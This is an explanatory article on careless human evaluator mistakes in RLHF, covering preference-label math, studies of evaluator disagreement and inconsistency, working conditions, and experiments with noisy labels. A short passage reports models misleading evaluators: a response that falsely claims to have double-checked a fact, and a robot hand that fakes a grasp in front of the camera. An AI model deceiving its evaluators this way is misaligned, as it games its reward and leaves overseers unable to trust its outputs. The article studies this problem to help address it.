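# Careless evaluator mistakes in reinforcement learning from human feedback

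## What is the problem of careless evaluator mistakes?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI models on people's judgments of their outputs. Companies use it mostly to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The people who judge the outputs, called evaluators, are often contract workers recruited by a specialist data vendor for the company training the model.

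Some human evaluators' judgments in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are wrong because the evaluator was tired, rushed or not really trying. These are careless mistakes, and the evaluator would have answered differently with enough time, attention and effort. Differences of taste are not careless mistakes. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert puts two short poems about an optimistic goldfish side by side and asks which is better. Two attentive readers could disagree without either having made a mistake.

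In their survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) listed careless mistakes among the method's weaknesses. They rated the problem "tractable", roughly meaning that better practice can deal with it, but acknowledged that the rating was borderline.

### From a comparison to a trained model

A language model first learns to continue text, much of it from the web. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that a model at this stage tends to reproduce the patterns in its training data, including harmful and biased ones. Developers want a better-behaved model, but nobody can write down a formula for a clear explanation or a kind tone. Lambert observes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.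 RLHF uses such comparisons to train the model in three steps.

Suppose a user pastes in a long email and asks for a summary. In the fourth paragraph, the sender moves a meeting from Tuesday to Thursday. Response A is one plain sentence that gives the new day as Thursday. Response B is three polished sentences that give the new day as Tuesday. An evaluator who reads the email will pick A, but one near the end of a long shift skims the email and picks B because it looks better.

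That choice completes the first step, collecting feedback. The training data now contains a preference label, which records that B is the better response to this prompt. The label doesn't show that the evaluator skimmed, and it usually doesn't show their hesitation either. Some early RLHF work let evaluators mark the strength of a preference on an eight-point scale, but, as Lambert notes, the developers still reduced the answer to a binary choice for training, so a weak preference for B counted as much as a strong one.

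In the second step, the developer trains a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Training adjusts the scores to fit the labels as well as possible, so the wrong label pushes B's score up and A's score down. Because the label doesn't include a reason, the reward model can learn to favor anything that distinguishes B from A, including B's length, its polish, and its wrong day.

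The third step trains the policy, the model that people will use. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty that keeps the policy from drifting too far from its starting point. No evaluator has to read these responses, so the wrong day can go unnoticed. One bad label among many thousands will hardly affect the policy, but if many labels are wrong in the same way, the policy learns to write like B.

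The link between scores and labels is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, now known as the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, and the probability depends only on the difference between them. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. A difference of 3 gives about 95%. In chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts the chance of winning a game in the same way.

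Training starts from the known labels and looks for scores that make them as probable as possible. Each label pushes the scores with a strength equal to the probability that the model had assigned to the opposite label. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, a correct label for A widens the gap with a strength of 0.27, while a careless label for B narrows it with a strength of 0.73. The wrong label pushes about 2.7 times as hard as the right one, and at a gap of 3 it pushes about 20 times as hard. Blatant mistakes thus affect the scores most, at least until correct labels on similar pairs outweigh them.

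The formula allows for some disagreement with the scores, but the predicted chance of a contrary label shrinks toward zero as the gap between the scores widens. At a gap of 5, it is below 1%. A careless evaluator, however, can get an easy pair wrong about as often as a hard one. Christiano and colleagues accounted for this in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which popularized the modern form of RLHF. Their evaluators compared short video clips of an AI system's behavior, and the researchers assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. This keeps the predicted probability of any label from rising above 95%, so a single absurd label has much less influence.

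### What Casper and colleagues say about it

The survey covers careless mistakes in one paragraph, headed "Humans make simple mistakes due to limited time, attention, or care," which mostly lists causes. Evaluators may lack interest in the task, and they lose focus, work under time pressure, and have ordinary human biases. Judging model outputs makes these problems worse because it is mentally taxing and sometimes distressing. Many evaluators earn a fixed sum per example, so they can earn more by cutting corners. Some knowledge workers now use chatbots to do their tasks, which defeats the purpose of collecting human feedback.

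Casper and colleagues support these causes with citations but don't estimate how common the mistakes are. Their list also includes errors that don't come from carelessness, such as common misconceptions and false memories. An evaluator who sincerely believes something false will still believe it when well rested, so correcting these errors takes expertise or a fact-check, and more care alone would not be enough. The list also covers labels that evaluators copy from a chatbot, which may well be correct but don't record what a person thought.

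Mistakes can be correlated across evaluators, meaning that several people tend to go wrong on the same item. This matters because shared errors do not cancel out over many labels, as purely random errors tend to. For example, when evaluators have to select text that satisfies certain constraints, they can drift toward evasive or empty responses, presumably because these contain little to object to.

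This warning is hard to fit into the simple mathematical model of RLHF that the same survey presents, in which a label depends only on the person, the example and random noise. In that model, carelessness can only count as noise. In an appendix, Casper and colleagues propose a fuller model. It replaces the single person with a varied population of evaluators, adds a term for the context in which each one works, and separates the example from the part of it that the evaluator sees. Fatigue and piece rates fit into the context term. A whole team can share a context, which is one way its members can end up making the same mistakes.

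### What "tractable" means

Casper and colleagues sort the problems of RLHF into two classes, tractable and fundamental. Developers could reasonably address a tractable problem within RLHF by improving how they carry it out. Overcoming a fundamental problem would take a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. Developers can ease a fundamental problem, but they should either avoid it by not using RLHF or compensate for it with other safety measures.

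The researchers concede in a footnote to the survey that this distinction is soft, and they give careless mistakes as an example of a marginal case. They call these mistakes tractable because simple evaluation mistakes are "clearly addressable despite not being possible to eliminate entirely." Appendix B, which gives a reason for each rating, adds that better working conditions and quality assurance can address the problem. The survey doesn't specify how few mistakes would be few enough, or how much developers had already reduced them by 2023.

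Both remedies also cost money, since slower work, better pay and second checks all raise the price of a label. In the same survey, Casper and colleagues list the tradeoff between the cost and quality of human feedback as a fundamental problem, because budgets are always finite. A developer can pay to reduce careless mistakes, but the money comes from the same budget that pays for more labels, longer conversations and harder examples.

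### Three neighboring problems

The survey lists carelessness as one of four items under the difficulty of good oversight. The other three can produce the same wrong label, so it helps to go back to the email and change the circumstances.

In one version, the evaluator sees the two summaries but not the email, so even a careful evaluator can't tell which day is right. Researchers call this partial observability. In the survey's example, evaluators watched flat images of a three-dimensional scene to train a robotic hand to grasp an object. The hand instead learned to move between the evaluators' viewpoint and the object, which looked the same on the screen as grasping it. Casper and colleagues consider this problem tractable because developers can show evaluators all the information the policy had, although it may be hard to present it clearly.

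An evaluator checking a 300-page contract full of interlocking clauses, instead of the email, could miss an error even with the whole document and unlimited time. The survey cites an experiment in which evaluators overlooked more than half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries despite having unlimited time. It rates this problem fundamental because human ability has limits that models may come to exceed.

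Finally, suppose response B includes a confident claim to have double-checked the date. The evaluator is alert and willing but trusts the claim. The response has misled the evaluator, and training rewards this because responses that win approval score higher whether or not they deserve it. The survey classifies this problem as fundamental too.

One rough way to tell carelessness from other causes of wrong labels is to show the same evaluator the same pair on the same screen after a rest, with no time limit and a reason to try. If the evaluator now gives the right label, the first label was a careless mistake. The test is harder to apply in practice because the causes overlap. Casper and colleagues note that limits on time, attention or care can amount to partial observability even when the full information is available. An evaluator who scrolls past the fourth paragraph is in the same position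 as one who never received it. Carelessness also overlaps with difficulty, because some judgments are possible in principle but would take more research than any developer will pay for. And a hurried reader is probably easier to mislead than a patient one.

Whether a mistake counts as careless matters because related problems are rated differently. Appendix B rates careless mistakes as tractable and human fallibility in the face of misleading outputs as fundamental, though it gives nearly the same reason for both, that the problem can't be fully overcome. The second is rated fundamental because training steers the policy toward whatever evaluators wrongly approve of. Mistakes that favor neither kind of response give the policy nothing to exploit, but a habit of skimming can be exploited because it rewards polish over accuracy. The case for calling carelessness tractable is therefore strongest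 when the mistakes are random, and it weakens as they start to favor one kind of response.

### Where human labels still matter in 2026

RLHF no longer dominates training the way it did when Casper and colleagues wrote. In 2022 the standard recipe was a single pipeline that ended with the reward model and the policy. Since then, according to Lambert and Timbers (2026) in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, developers have shifted toward rewards for results that a computer can check, such as a correct math answer or code that passes its tests, and toward merging specialist models into one. AI judges, models that grade other models' outputs, have taken over part of the remaining work.

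Developers now use human preference labels mainly for responses that have no checkable answer. Microsoft AI (2026) trained its MAI-Thinking-1 model with a separate branch for helpfulness, safety and style. That branch combined AI judges and automatic checks with a reward model trained only on human preference data from evaluators at several vendors. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a similar split, in which one of the specialist models learned conversation primarily through RLHF, on data that included newly collected preferences. Developers also use human judgments to evaluate models. According to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*, these judgments give a direct signal of whether better benchmark results make for a better experience.

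Some developers use an existing reward model instead of recruiting evaluators. *Rufus-Air* (2026) keeps an RLHF stage for open-ended quality but takes its scores from a public reward model, so any errors that model learned in its own training can carry over. It is hard for outsiders to know how much human labeling the leading models rely on because, as Lambert notes, their exact balance of human and AI preference data is not public.

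## How often do evaluators make careless mistakes, and why?

Preference labels don't show how closely the evaluator read, and most prompts have no answer key. Researchers have to infer how many labels are careless mistakes, usually from how often evaluators contradict each other, an expert, or their own earlier answers. But people also disagree or change their minds for good reasons, so none of the figures below is a rate of careless mistakes.

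### Disagreement between evaluators

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets in which several people judged every pair of responses. In MultiPref, four evaluators compared each of about 10,000 pairs and marked their preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five evaluators gave each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the difference between the two scores as the preference. They counted a pair as diverging if evaluators preferred different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. Preferences diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and about 24% in HelpSteer2.

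The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. Over 75% of the disagreements involved factors such as verbosity, complexity or an unclear prompt. Verbosity contributed to 38% of the disagreements in the MultiPref sample and 44% in the HelpSteer2 sample. For example, one answer to a question about necklaces was 356 words long and the other was 53, and two attentive people could reasonably prefer different ones. Some prompts can also be read in two ways. When one user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a database program, one response described the server and the other imitated its command line.

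A category that Zhang and colleagues call "errors" played a part in 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, which is between 5% and 6% of all pairs in each dataset. These errors are faults in the responses, such as invented facts or garbled text, not proven mistakes by evaluators. Some evaluators may have missed the fault, while others may have seen it and thought it minor.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from evaluators' individual tastes rather than their errors. Their analysis supports the slightly weaker claim that most disagreements could have come from taste, because they judged the causes from the text without asking the evaluators. For example, if an evaluator skims an email about a moved meeting and picks the longer, more polished summary, the resulting disagreement looks like a difference of opinion about verbosity.

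Even where one response is clearly better, the share of pairs with a disagreement can differ from the share of wrong labels. Suppose evaluators answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed. Half of those answers are right by luck, so 5% of the labels are wrong. If errors are independent, the chance that four evaluators all label a pair correctly is 0.95⁴, or about 81%, and nearly all of the other 19% of pairs will show a disagreement. A 5% error rate can therefore produce a disagreement rate of about 19%. Correlated errors can instead make the disagreement rate lower than the error rate. If all four evaluators skim and pick the worse response because it is more polished, the pair shows no disagreement even though all four labels are wrong.

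Whether a disagreement between evaluators indicates a mistake also depends on the task. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, give the example of counting how often the name Susan occurs in a document. If two people get different counts, at least one of them has made a mistake, but if they disagree about whether a sentence is sexist, possibly neither has. As a caution about agreement, Kraus and Kroll retell a story about UCLA researchers who were sorting TV shows by violence. The researchers worked so hard to make their evaluators agree that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as a crime series.

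Evaluators' labels can be compared with the judgments of an expert or the researchers instead of a second evaluator. The share of labels that contradict this reference is called the noise rate. Casper and colleagues collected figures from three early RLHF projects, in which agreement among evaluators or between evaluators and researchers ranged from 63% to 77%. Carelessness explains only part of the disagreement on the other 23% to 37% of comparisons. Experts have their own tastes, and a careful evaluator who lacks the expert's knowledge will contradict the expert on hard questions.

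### Evaluators who contradict themselves

Comparing a person's ratings with their own earlier ratings rules out differences in taste and knowledge between people. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, did this with PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses. They found 683 pairs of ratings in which the same person had rated responses to nearly identical prompts. They called 136 of these pairs (about 20%) inconsistent because the ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave ratings of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to the same exchange, in which a user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help.

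The 20% figure may overstate carelessness, because both the prompts and the responses were identical in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs. In the other 71, the evaluator may have had a good reason to give a different score. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median evaluator in PRISM was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs, and argue from this that the problem goes well beyond a few unreliable people. But the overall rate could be as low as 20% only if people with many similar pairs were far more consistent than people with few, whose individual percentages are based on very little data.

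To study the causes, the researchers narrowed the set to 44 cases in which the prompt, response and model were all the same. They chose these cases because the ratings were inconsistent, so the number doesn't show how often people contradict themselves. They classified 25 as "non-attitudes," meaning that the evaluator had no real preference to report, as with the greeting. Another 14 were "constructed preferences," which people form on the spot from whatever stands out at the time. One evaluator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. One of the 44 cases looked like a real but unsettled political view.

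The researchers attributed the remaining four to confusion about the task or careless reading. In one of them, the chatbot had only repeated the user's question. The evaluator rated this useless response 1 one time and 47 the other.

Ghafouri and colleagues attributed four of the 44 cases (9%) to carelessness, but it could account for more. They inferred the causes largely from the content and acknowledge that they couldn't observe what evaluators were thinking. One evaluator rated a correct factual explanation 89 and 15. In another case, the user wanted a short story about chicken and dumplings and got advice on writing a cookbook, which the same person rated 100 and 50. The researchers classified the cookbook case as a constructed preference, since the advice might seem helpful or irrelevant, but an evaluator who hadn't read the request properly could have given the same scores.

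Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone does not explain their findings. They report that inconsistencies persist among evaluators who pass attention checks and rate unambiguous items consistently, and that inconsistency varies with the wording and type of content. This is good evidence that carelessness is not the only cause, but weaker evidence that it is not a major one. An evaluator can pass a check early in a session and skim an hour later, and people probably skim most when the content is dull, such as a greeting.

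A second dataset, PluriHarms, contains people's ratings of how harmful a prompt is, from 0 to 100. Nobody had rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers compared the same evaluator's ratings of similar prompts, using seven pairs. In three pairs, both prompts made the same request in different words. One evaluator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. In the other four pairs, one prompt was worse, for example because it asked for a more graphic story about children abusing a cat. In 7.9% of comparisons within these four pairs, the evaluator rated the milder prompt over 15 points more harmful. This is probably the study's closest estimate of how often evaluators make blatant mistakes, although it depends on the researchers' judgment of which prompt was worse.

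Inconsistent evaluators in PluriHarms also tended to be lenient. The more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. Filtering out highly inconsistent evaluators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers conclude that inconsistency doesn't push ratings equally in both directions.

Ordinary carelessness could produce much of this pattern. Random ratings on a 100-point scale average about 50, so for a prompt that attentive people rate at 80, a random rating will usually be too low. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 also can't be very inconsistent. The flipped verdicts show that the choice of evaluators matters, but not which verdicts were right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this kind of filtering would improve a reward model.

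*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a retest that used comparisons instead of single ratings to find out whether people prefer chatbot responses that draw on stored facts about them. Participants, recruited online and paid $14 an hour, compared responses to their own past questions. The researchers removed 151 of the 972 judgments, about 16%, because of incomplete response pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behavior. An incomplete pair can be a technical fault, so the removed judgments may not all reflect carelessness. Some careless answers will also have passed the checks.

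Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of them, a test-retest agreement of 68.0%. Agreement was 73.9% when the participant had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better."

A short calculation converts agreement into a rate of slips. Suppose each person has a stable preference and picks against it with probability e in either session. The two answers match if both are right or both are wrong:

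agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

An agreement of 68% corresponds to an e of 20%, since 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. For the "much better" group e is about 15%, and for the "slightly better" group about 29%. Counting every change as a slip makes these estimates too high if some people changed their minds or moved to "about the same," which the scale also allowed. The estimates are too low if people make the same mistake twice, as a habitual skimmer would. The sample is also small, so even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the 68% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

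Carelessness should affect clear and close cases about equally, so the extra inconsistency on slight preferences, compared with strong ones, more likely comes from the choices being close. But one group had only 46 comparisons and the other 29, so the difference could also be due to chance.

### Time pressure

Evidence about why evaluators get careless is weaker than evidence that they are inconsistent. The evidence on time limits, pay and fatigue in this work comes mainly from surveys and workers' accounts. These show that the conditions exist and that workers believe they lead to mistakes, but not how many labels are wrong as a result. To measure the effect of time pressure, a researcher would give similar evaluators the same pairs of responses under different time limits and compare the labels.

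The largest of these sources is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a September 2025 report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity that draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 interviews. Some employers assign an estimated time to each task, and more than half of the workers who had such estimates felt the estimates were often too short to do the task accurately. AWU-CWA, the Alphabet Workers Union, campaigns for better conditions, and the survey covers data work in general, not just preference labels. Still, the workers were describing their own tasks, and few other people would know whether the time was enough.

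Brad Salomons, a former government employee who took up AI training work in semi-retirement, was used to checking everything two or three times. Salomons (2026) recalls in *digital boss* that software in the new job calculated performance from the time spent on each task, and that anyone who went over the limit lost the task to someone else. Salomons was quick with computers but still had to rush, and calls the limits a "crazy reverse incentive" for work that needs accuracy.

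Some employers have explicitly asked evaluators to work quickly. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* reports that Google instructed contractors working on Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, to grade some answers from their current knowledge or a quick web search, without a "rigorous fact check." In one training example, contractors had to judge Bard's advice on doses of a blood pressure drug. An evaluator who followed these instructions and missed a wrong dose would have made the mistake because the employer allowed too little time to check.

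Speed alone is poor evidence of carelessness. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), evaluators read 60 pairs of stories of about 500 words each and rated them on six dimensions. The median time per pair ranged from 108 seconds for the fastest evaluator to 418 for the slowest. Reading both stories in 108 seconds requires a pace of more than 550 words a minute, with no time left for the ratings. The researchers nevertheless kept the data of one very fast evaluator, a professional reader with a degree in English. This person's pace had stayed steady, and the overall results didn't depend on those ratings. The steady pace rules out a late rush, but the evaluator could still have skimmed every pair.

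### Pay and fatigue

Casper and colleagues mention pay per item, which gives evaluators an incentive to hurry. For example, an evaluator paid a dollar per comparison earns $12 an hour by spending five minutes on each and $30 an hour by spending two. Hourly pay removes this incentive, though a timer can still pressure evaluators to rush.

The workers in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey earned a median of $15 an hour. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for time without tasks. Unpaid waiting gives people a reason to accept whatever task comes up, even if they aren't fit to do it well. These figures suggest why workers might be careless, but the survey didn't compare the accuracy of better-paid and worse-paid workers.

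Insecure work can also lead to long sessions. A 2026 feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), follows a writer given the pseudonym Katya. Her first project for Mercor, a company that sells training data, ended without warning after a few days. When Mercor offered her another early on a Sunday evening, rating chatbot conversations with real users, she accepted at once and worked until she had to sleep. Her account includes no measure of rating quality, so it doesn't show whether her last ratings that night were worse than her first, though they plausibly were.

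Research on evaluator fatigue often assumes the effect instead of measuring it. Kraus and Kroll advise researchers to keep tasks short because long or complex ones raise the risk of errors from fatigue, but they don't estimate by how much. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) simulates evaluators over two working days, with moods that vary and fatigue that rises as they pass set numbers of labels. The simulation can help test ways of assigning work, but the researchers chose the settings that determine how quickly the simulated evaluators tire. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in an evaluator's state distort labels systematically.

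### Handing the work to a chatbot

An evaluator who is tired, bored or short of time can now ask a chatbot for the answer. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors who worked on OpenAI's models. Some of their projects involve more than ten thousand people. Two of the contractors said colleagues had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor, who had received a termination letter, admitted using AI and described getting no joy from the work and needing "a little boost." Mercor, which had hired two of the three, told Cox that its contracts forbid using AI this way and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

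These dismissals don't give a rate, because they include only the people who got caught. According to an internal document, the contractors who check other people's work are not allowed to use AI detection tools, which it describes as unreliable. They look instead for signs such as repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. Most of these signs appear only in written comments, so an evaluator who asks a chatbot which of two responses is better and clicks on its choice leaves no wording or punctuation to check.

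*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* provides some evidence of what labels would look like if evaluators let a chatbot answer for them. The researchers gave a language model the same stored facts about a participant and asked it to predict which response that person had preferred. It was right on 59.6% of the clear preferences, not much better than always guessing the more common answer. It also favored responses that used the stored facts much more often than the participants did. If a similar model had answered for those participants, about four in ten of these labels would have been wrong, and the labels would have systematically favored personalization. However, personal taste is especially hard to predict, and a chatbot may well do better than a tired evaluator on questions of fact.

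Some evaluators don't even consult a chatbot. A fourth contractor, who had trained models for several AI companies, told Cox about either choosing at random without paying attention or deliberately picking the worst response. Choosing at random is the clearest case of carelessness, and about half of those choices will be right by luck, whereas deliberately picking the worst response is sabotage and goes against the better response every time. The contractor wasn't sure that it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating prompts too.

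## What do the mistakes do to the trained model?

Careless mistakes that favor neither response mostly add noise to what the reward model learns, and more labels can make up for the loss. More labels don't help when the mistakes favor one kind of response, because the reward model learns the evaluators' habit as if it were a preference.

### Random error

The simplest model of carelessness treats every label as either an attentive judgment or a guess. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, describe an evaluator who pays attention with probability t and otherwise flips a coin. If attentive people prefer response A with probability p, the expected share of labels for A is:

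recorded preference = t·p + (1 − t)/2

For a fairly clear pair with p = 0.9 and an evaluator who is attentive 80% of the time (t = 0.8), the recorded preference for A is 0.72 + 0.10 = 0.82. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two scores falls from 2.20 to 1.52, but A still scores higher. The same is true for any t above zero, because guessing pulls the recorded preference toward 50% but never past it.

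Large gaps shrink proportionally more than small ones. With the same evaluator, a gap of 0.2 falls to 0.16, while a gap of 5 falls to about 2.1. The reward model still scores a disastrous answer below a good one, but the difference between the scores is too small. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula that recovers the original gap from the shrunken one. The formula requires the share of flipped labels, which developers usually don't know.

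More data can make up for random error, though close pairs need a lot of it. If attentive people prefer A 60% of the time, about 100 labels put the result two standard errors above 50%. With t = 0.8, the recorded preference falls to 58%, and the same certainty takes about 150 labels. With t = 0.5, the recorded preference is 55%, and the number of labels needed rises to about 400. The margin over 50% is proportional to t, and the number of labels needed is inversely proportional to the square of that margin, so random error multiplies the number needed by roughly 1/t².

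Developers rarely collect hundreds of labels on one pair, but the reward model can pool labels across many similar pairs. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proves an error bound for whole datasets that leads to the same rule. The bound is proportional to 1/(1 − 2ε) and to 1/√n, where ε is the share of flipped labels and n is the number of labels. Guesses make up 1 − t of the labels and half of them are wrong, so ε = (1 − t)/2 and the first factor is 1/t. Keeping the bound constant therefore takes 1/t² times as many labels. The proof assumes a training method that corrects for a known flip rate, so it doesn't guarantee the same result for ordinary training.

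### Systematic error

Now suppose the inattentive evaluator doesn't flip a coin but picks the longer response with probability q. If p is the share of attentive people who prefer the longer response, the formula becomes:

recorded preference for the longer response = t·p + (1 − t)·q

With p = 0.4, t = 0.7 and q = 0.9, the longer response gets 0.28 + 0.27 = 0.55 of the labels, even though attentive people prefer the shorter one. With 100 labels, 55% is only about one standard error above half, so a developer might still doubt the result, but with 10,000 labels it is ten standard errors above half, and the developer would be almost certain, wrongly, that people prefer the longer response.

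The table below uses the same t and q for three kinds of pairs. A positive gap means that the longer response scores higher.

| Attentive people who prefer the longer response | Labels for the longer response | Correct score gap | Learned score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | −2.20 | −0.66 |
| 40% | 55% | −0.41 | +0.20 |
| 50% | 62% | 0 | +0.49 |

Careless labels reverse the ranking only for the close pair. When 10% of attentive people prefer the longer response, more than half of the labels would have to be careless to reverse the ranking. But the longer response gains from careless labels in every row, including the last, where the two responses are equally good. A policy can exploit this on any prompt by writing more.

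Length is one example. If the leniency that Ghafouri and colleagues found among inconsistent evaluators came from carelessness, it would have a similar effect.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

The formulas give the direction of the damage but not how much worse the policy's responses become. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured this by corrupting labels on purpose. They trained a policy, the 770-million-parameter language model T5-Large, to summarize Reddit posts and to reply helpfully in conversations. They treated the scores from an 11-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the truth.

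For each prompt, the starting policy wrote eight responses, which the researchers grouped at random into four pairs. They then introduced noise rates from 5% to 50% in three ways:

- Random noise flipped every label with the same probability.
- Stochastic noise drew each label from a Bradley-Terry probability, so errors fell mostly on pairs with similar scores.
- Gaussian noise added a random amount to each response's score before comparing the two.

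The researchers trained the policy on these labels with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that doesn't use a separate reward model. They measured the win rate, the share of test prompts on which the gold model preferred the trained policy's response to the starting policy's. Below a noise rate of 30%, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at a noise rate of 45%, with a win rate above 50%, but training on completely random labels made the policy worse than the starting policy. The three kinds of noise did similar harm at the same rate.

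Carelessness alone is unlikely to raise the noise rate to the steep part of this curve. A noise rate of 40% would require 80% of labels to be guesses. But carelessness adds to errors from other causes. If attentive evaluators already contradict the reference on 30% of pairs, the noise rate reaches 40% when half of the labels are guesses.

Gao and colleagues also tried to limit the damage. They tried a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting policy and more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Neither helped, and both sometimes made the results worse. Keeping only pairs with a clear difference in quality worked better. At a confidence threshold of 80%, this filter discarded over half the pairs but consistently improved the results under stochastic and Gaussian noise. At 99%, too little data remained and performance fell.

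The filter did not help against random flips, which affect clear pairs as well as close ones, as many careless mistakes do. The filter also had an unrealistic advantage because the researchers calculated confidence from the gold model's scores.

None of the three kinds of noise systematically favors a surface feature such as length or polish. The finding that the noise rate matters more than the type of noise therefore applies only to errors without such a bias. If all the errors favored longer answers, an error rate that is harmless in these experiments could still reverse close pairs.

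Later experiments with larger models also found that moderate random error does limited damage. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B, which has about ten times as many parameters as T5-Large. Its average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, was 84.3% with the original labels, 75.7% with half of the labels made arbitrary, and 53.2%, close to chance, with entirely random labels. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) also used Llama-3.1-8B, to check a mathematical analysis of mislabeled data. It found that training tolerates many flipped labels when the data is plentiful and the preferred and rejected responses are easy to tell apart. Training needs far more examples when the responses are harder to tell apart or the noise rate is high.

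Large datasets may be robust to mistakes partly because each extra label adds little. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The achievable improvement grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and the same law held with noisy labels. If it also applies to coin-flip errors, an attention rate of 50% would make 300,000 labels only as informative as about 75,000, but would reduce the achievable improvement by only about 6%. The law also limits how far the policy should move from its starting point before higher scores no longer mean better responses. With fewer useful labels, the policy reaches that limit sooner.

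Random error can damage a reward model while barely changing its accuracy, so a developer who tracks only accuracy could miss the damage. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped up to half of the labels in a public preference dataset and trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Swapping about 16% of labels halved the smaller model's average score gap, and swapping about 33% halved the larger model's. Yet swapping 10% of labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. This fits the coin-flip formula, in which gaps shrink but the order stays the same.

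Wu also found that the scores depended more on length as the labels got worse. The correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped, although the swaps had nothing to do with length. Length may be easier to learn from noisy data than accuracy or relevance. Random error in the labels can lead to systematic error in the reward model.

Wu also used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each prompt. With half the labels swapped, the chosen responses scored no higher than random picks on a reward model trained on the original labels. The damaged model's own scores still kept rising as it had more responses to choose from, so a developer watching them would have thought the responses were improving.

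Fewer experiments make the errors depend on the responses. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) varied the probability of a flip from pair to pair and related it to length. Performance under DPO and SimPO, a similar method, fell rapidly as flips became more common. These flips are closer to real carelessness than uniform ones, but errors that are more likely on long responses don't necessarily favor those responses.

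### Real evaluators and simulated ones

All of these experiments use simulated mistakes rather than observed ones. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared human labels with simulated ones on tasks where a simulated two-legged figure learned to stand, walk or run. Fifty people judged each pair of movements, and the majority decided the human label. The simulated label always favored the movement that scored higher on a hand-written formula.

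Policies trained on the two sets of labels performed similarly until the last of ten rounds of feedback, after which those trained on human labels fell behind. On standing, they reached 61% of the performance of a policy trained directly on the formula, compared with 96% for policies trained on simulated labels. The differences were smaller for walking (80% against 91%) and running (53% against 60%).

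Random carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because taking the majority answer of 50 people should cancel most individual mistakes. Agreement between evaluators also rose during training, even though the policy learned less well from their labels. They may have missed the same errors. The figure trained to walk from human labels ran instead, with both feet off the ground at once, which is easy to miss in a short clip. But the comparison also favors the simulated labels, because the formula that produced them was also used to score the policies.

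In the first round, when both conditions used identical pairs, the human labels led to better policies than the simulated ones. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to people marking many pairs as ties, whereas the formula behind the simulated labels never produced ties. Keeping only the pairs with the highest agreement didn't reliably help. For walking, those pairs led to 56% of the benchmark performance, compared with 87% for a random selection. Agreement is therefore a poor guide to which labels to keep, at least for this kind of task.

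### How training exploits shortcuts

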